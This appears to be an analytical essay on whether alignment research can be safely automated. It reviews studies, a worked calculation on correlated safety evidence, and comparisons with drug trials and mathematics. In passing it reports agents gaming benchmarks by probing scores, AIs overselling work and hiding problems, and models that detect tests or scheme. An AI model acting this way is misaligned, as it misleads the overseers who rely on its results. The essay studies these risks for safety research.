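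Africa also predicted that AI would not substantially automate research taste or alignment-specific judgment within 18 months. Part of that forecast already looks doubtful. In October, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments on eight machine-learning problems. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A second model, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code, so that differences in coding skill would not affect the comparison.

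Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt was the baseline. The main measure was the processor time the best expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed, so a ratio of 2 means the model needed half as much. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost.

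This figure had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of time, doubled only about every 15 months.

Models did much worse on TASTE, the benchmark of safety proposals, where even the best did little better than guessing. TASTE did not report results for Opus 5.5, so newer models may explain some of the difference. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems for their quick, clear feedback, and a model could learn from one experiment before choosing the next, whereas the models judging safety proposals never found out how any proposal would have turned out.

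So models have overcome the supposed limit on their research taste where experiments return a reliable score. This is a reason to be cautious about claiming that they can't learn the rest of research judgment. It doesn't show how they will learn the kinds of judgment for which no such score exists.

### The argument from undetected errors

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could go badly wrong even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it. They consider a plan in which present AI agents and human researchers assess the risk from a more capable successor. If the estimated risk is low enough, the company puts the successor to work, and the successor then helps assess the next model. They worry that an assessment could look convincing but be wrong.

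Alignment research relies on proxies, such as honesty tests, whose results have to be interpreted by people, who can make mistakes. Chen and colleagues say their own study avoids this problem because an objective benchmark decides whether a fix works.

A benchmark can show which of two methods scores higher, but the result still needs interpreting. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly lowered a model's general abilities. On a test of following instructions, the chosen method for each of the ten faults scored below the original model, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. All ten passed because the test was too small to reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be chance. The researchers explain that a pass rules out a collapse in the model's abilities but does not show that they are unchanged.

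If developers train agents on human approval, the agents learn to avoid mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are increasingly ones that reviewers miss. Something similar happened in program repair, where the faulty patches that passed the tests had errors the tests didn't cover.

Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent testing a model for hidden scheming might name the file `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal to the model that it was being tested. They add that reviewers may rush when they have a large amount of agents' work to check.

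Current agents provide some evidence for this concern. In the study by Wen and colleagues, one trick was to work out a hidden correct answer by changing a single answer and seeing whether the score rose. Some shortcuts also worked on the harder questions meant to show whether a method generalised, so this standard safeguard didn't expose them. The researchers caught these tricks, but nobody knows how many others they missed. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AIs that oversell their work and fail to mention problems, mostly on harder tasks.

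Human researchers also make systematic mistakes, and science has still progressed. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the "aether", and gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. The mistake wasted research effort but was not dangerous, and later experiments could correct it. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment researchers can rely on the same process, because an overconfident assessment could lead people to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error.

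### Ten results and one assumption

Many reassuring results may be much weaker evidence than they seem if they all depend on the same theory. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming, but all depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave.

Suppose the model initially has a 20% chance of being misaligned, or odds of 1 to 4. Ten studies then produce results that are each three times as likely if the model is safe as if it is misaligned. If the studies are independent, each one divides the odds of misalignment by three, and after all ten the chance is about 4 in a million.

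Suppose all ten studies assume that the model cannot distinguish a test from real use, and there is a 10% chance this assumption is false. If it is false, a misaligned model will behave well in every test, so the ten studies will produce the same results whether or not the model is safe.

```
independent:        odds = 1/4 × 1/3^10             = 1 to 236,196
shared assumption:  odds = 1/4 × (0.9/3^10 + 0.1)   ≈ 1 to 40
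```

In the second line, the 0.9 covers the case where the assumption holds, and the 0.1 covers the case where the tests show nothing. The chance of misalignment is now about 2.4%, nearly 6,000 times higher.

| Reassuring results | Chance of misalignment if results are independent | Chance if they share the doubtful assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 3.2% |
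| 10 | 0.0004% | 2.4% |
| 20 | 0.000000007% | 2.4% |

After the first few results, more of the same kind hardly help. A hundred more would still leave the chance at about 2.4%. One equally strong result from a method that did not need the assumption would reduce it to 0.8%, and research that cut the doubt about the assumption from 10% to 1% would reduce it to 0.25%. Automation makes the hundred extra results easy to produce, but they would lower the chance less than either alternative.

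The result depends on the 10%, which nobody knows how to measure in practice, and researchers may not have noticed that they are making the assumption. Human researchers share assumptions too, but Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, points out in a reply to *Alignment is not solved* that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. If copies of one model do most of the research, they are likely to make the same mistakes. Using models from several companies would probably help, though they are trained on much of the same text.

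An agent could instead pick out a few key papers for people to read closely. That makes the evidence easier to combine, but people then have to trust the agent's choice of papers.

### Outcomes that are unsafe to observe

The most direct way to test a drug is to give it to a patient. Testing it on cells in a dish is safer but less informative. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that most research involves a similar trade-off between direct and safe feedback. The trade-off may be much worse for alignment than for work on making AI more capable.

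For example, developers who want an AI system that makes money could score it on trading with pretend money, then on trading with real money, and finally on raising the value of a company. The risk rises at each step, but even at the last one, a company can survive a bad result and learn from it. A good idea for making models more capable may be hard to recognize, but it eventually improves a score.

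Alignment research has no such series of steps leading to the result that matters most. Researchers can't release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and adjust its training. They could train AI to produce research that looks good to human evaluators, but the note suggests this would be unwise.

The largest difference from drug discovery is that small trials may reveal less about AI systems. Drug companies find out which drugs fail in people by running trials, with few patients at first and doctors watching. A company can also release an AI system to a few users first, but a system that behaves well when it has little power might not when it has a lot.

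Carlsmith accepts that nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would take over given a real opportunity. He denies that this makes experiments inadequate, because people often predict things they have never seen. For example, he can be confident that an acquaintance, Bob, wouldn't stab him if handed a butcher's knife, even if he has never handed Bob one. The comparison is partly fair, but we know a great deal about people like Bob, and Bob is probably not pretending. Carlsmith also regards AI systems that subvert the tests as a crucial problem.

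Researchers can observe today's weaker models in use, which is how they discovered many of the faults of 2025. The disagreement is mostly about whether lessons from weak models will hold for much stronger ones. Leike expects progress towards an automated researcher to be gradual, so safeguards can improve along with the models. But he also says researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what models produce. Later, the work may feel like improving the score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust.

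Feedback can be slow even when it is safe to collect. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of methods because each was quick to train. Harder faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers may need many of these long runs to observe them reliably. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

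### Evaluating the researcher as well as the research

Carlsmith is more hopeful than Bowkis and colleagues, partly because people can evaluate work without checking its content directly. A reader can evaluate a string theory textbook by following the physics, or by considering the authors' reputations and who reviewed it. Similarly, people who cannot fully judge an AI system's research can still gather evidence about the system that produced it.

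One way to do this is to study how behaviour carries over from easy tasks to hard ones. Suppose people can judge answers to physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. The result gives some indication of how a model trained on level 2 would do at level 3. They can also look inside the model for signs of deception.

Carlsmith thinks much alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists, since they can examine any part of a model and repeat an experiment at computer speed. Carlsmith is more worried about conceptual research, where no experiment or proof can settle a question and people can only think and argue about it. Philosophy and predictions about the distant future are examples, and people have often failed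 to agree on either.

But Carlsmith thinks automated experiments could help evaluate conceptual research. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach the right answers. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help people notice them. Thousands of such experiments might show which methods of supervision work.

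This is a good reason to begin with experiments, but it holds only if methods that work for string theory also work for questions about alignment, and if the models are not deliberately distorting the evidence. Carlsmith thinks models good enough to automate the work might well not be scheming, especially if they arrive soon and resemble current ones, but does not take this for granted.

Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less than it seems. Carlsmith agrees that an overall safety assessment is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. Unlike them, Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that a human-level automated researcher won't require many conceptual advances beyond what people can manage.

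### Training on easier tasks

Another reply is that AI could learn judgment from tasks that people can score. For instance, researchers might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it would also become good at designing new ones.

The history of theorem proving gives this idea some support. Proof checkers scored only whether a proof was valid, but systems trained with them also became good at choosing intermediate results and recognising useful theories. The systems had also learned from human mathematics, so the checkers account for only part of this improvement.

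Bowkis and colleagues point out that an agent trained on flawed honesty tests may learn only to predict flawed tests. To find out whether its skill carries over to a harder task, people need a way to evaluate that task, which is what they lacked to begin with. A theory good enough to predict how training generalises could solve this problem. So could testing agents on finished research projects that they have never seen but whose results people already know.

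According to *Alignment is not solved*, Leike's team spent much of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. The team's best guess was that the tasks for which it had reliable answers didn't benefit from careful reasoning, so its methods had little to improve. If that is right, tasks that have reliable answers and do benefit from careful reasoning could make a real difference, but researchers would first have to find them.

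### Splitting a judgment into parts

People might be able to judge the parts of a safety assessment even if they cannot judge the whole. In one approach, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and the dispute narrows to a single point that a person can decide. Mathematicians already do something similar when they use a checker to verify a very long proof one line at a time.

But unlike a proof, a safety assessment has no fixed rules for combining its parts. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods are not designed to combine uncertain judgments that may all be wrong for the same reason. In the example of the ten results, a person could judge every study correctly and still be badly wrong about the total.

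Some of the parts will also be hard to judge. For example, researchers might deliberately make a small model deceptive, experiment on it, and then have to decide how much the results reveal about a much larger model. Splitting the work is still worthwhile if each part is easier than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

In the same reply to Leike, Pfau adds that the judgments people need to check may be hard to find. An agent writing ordinary research code decides what to plot and which patterns to mention. These decisions occur throughout the work, and people cannot review every one.

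Bowkis and colleagues propose having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. Another agent would read only these studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. If it succeeded, people could concentrate on the new studies. They would have less to read and fewer connections between results to work out, but an assumption shared by all the original studies could remain in the new ones.

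### Where the design of metrics belongs

Cotton-Barratt divides alignment work into three kinds. Empirical research means designing and running experiments once someone has decided what to aim for. Conceptual research means working out what to aim for, how to achieve it and how to measure it. Direct alignment work means making a particular AI system behave better, for instance by checking its training data or supervising its training.

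Cotton-Barratt classes designing metrics as conceptual research, because it is easy to imagine machines automating experiments without automating metric design. In practice, the people who run the experiments often design the metrics too, and Cotton-Barratt says this is often the hardest part of the work. Alignment experiments require much the same skills as making AI more capable, so companies will develop those skills anyway. Conceptual work is harder to automate because it lacks a reliable signal of progress.

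This makes the prediction by Wen and colleagues less comforting. If the bottleneck moves from running experiments to designing evaluations, progress will depend on work that gets much less good feedback than experiments do. Cotton-Barratt concludes that specifying better things to measure is becoming more important, and that speeding up the automation of experiments is not a priority.

Machines may take over some of this design as well, since a model can already draft test scenarios. But Bowkis and colleagues warn that a flaw in a metric passes into all the research that optimises for it. A bad metric can therefore do more harm than a bad method, because it can misdirect thousands of experiments instead of wasting one.

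### Which precedent fits which work

Drug screening is the best comparison for the search for training methods that improve benchmark scores. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues tried methods in bulk, much as a robot tests compounds, and the usefulness of a high score depends on its predictive validity. Like later drug tests in cells and animals, the study's held-out benchmarks and audits are useful but still proxies. By this comparison, a better audit may help more than many more attempts. Alignment researchers have one advantage over chemists because they can easily try a promising method on several other models.

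Mathematics is a better guide to formal results, such as proofs about how a debate between AI systems would work under stated assumptions. Carlsmith also mentions an attempt to define mathematically when a model can be defended against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. AI systems may soon be able to prove many such results, if they cannot already.

The hard part will be choosing the right statement to prove. Mathematicians agreed on what Fermat's Last Theorem meant long before anyone proved it, but researchers have no such agreement on what counts as deception by a model. Africa's example of this difficulty is defining "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to write a test and be confident that it tests the right thing. A theorem based on the wrong definition could be valid but irrelevant to the danger.

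Audit findings are most like the reports that curl's maintainers receive. Researchers can read the transcript and repeat the scenario, much as a maintainer can run a reproducer, but someone still has to decide whether the behaviour matters. For example, it is odd for a model to report its employer for dumping clean water, but whether that behaviour is dangerous depends on what else the model might report and to whom. If agents find thousands of such cases, the people sorting them could become as overloaded as curl's maintainers.

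Unlike most software, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result. A clean audit is therefore weaker evidence than a clean scan of a program, which is already weak evidence.

No successful precedent fits conceptual work very well. The closest precedent of any kind is probably Lenat's program AM, whose choice of concepts got worse as it moved away from familiar mathematics. Current models know far more than AM did and may be much better at choosing concepts. But AM's ratings of its own concepts had no independent check, and most conceptual alignment research also lacks one.
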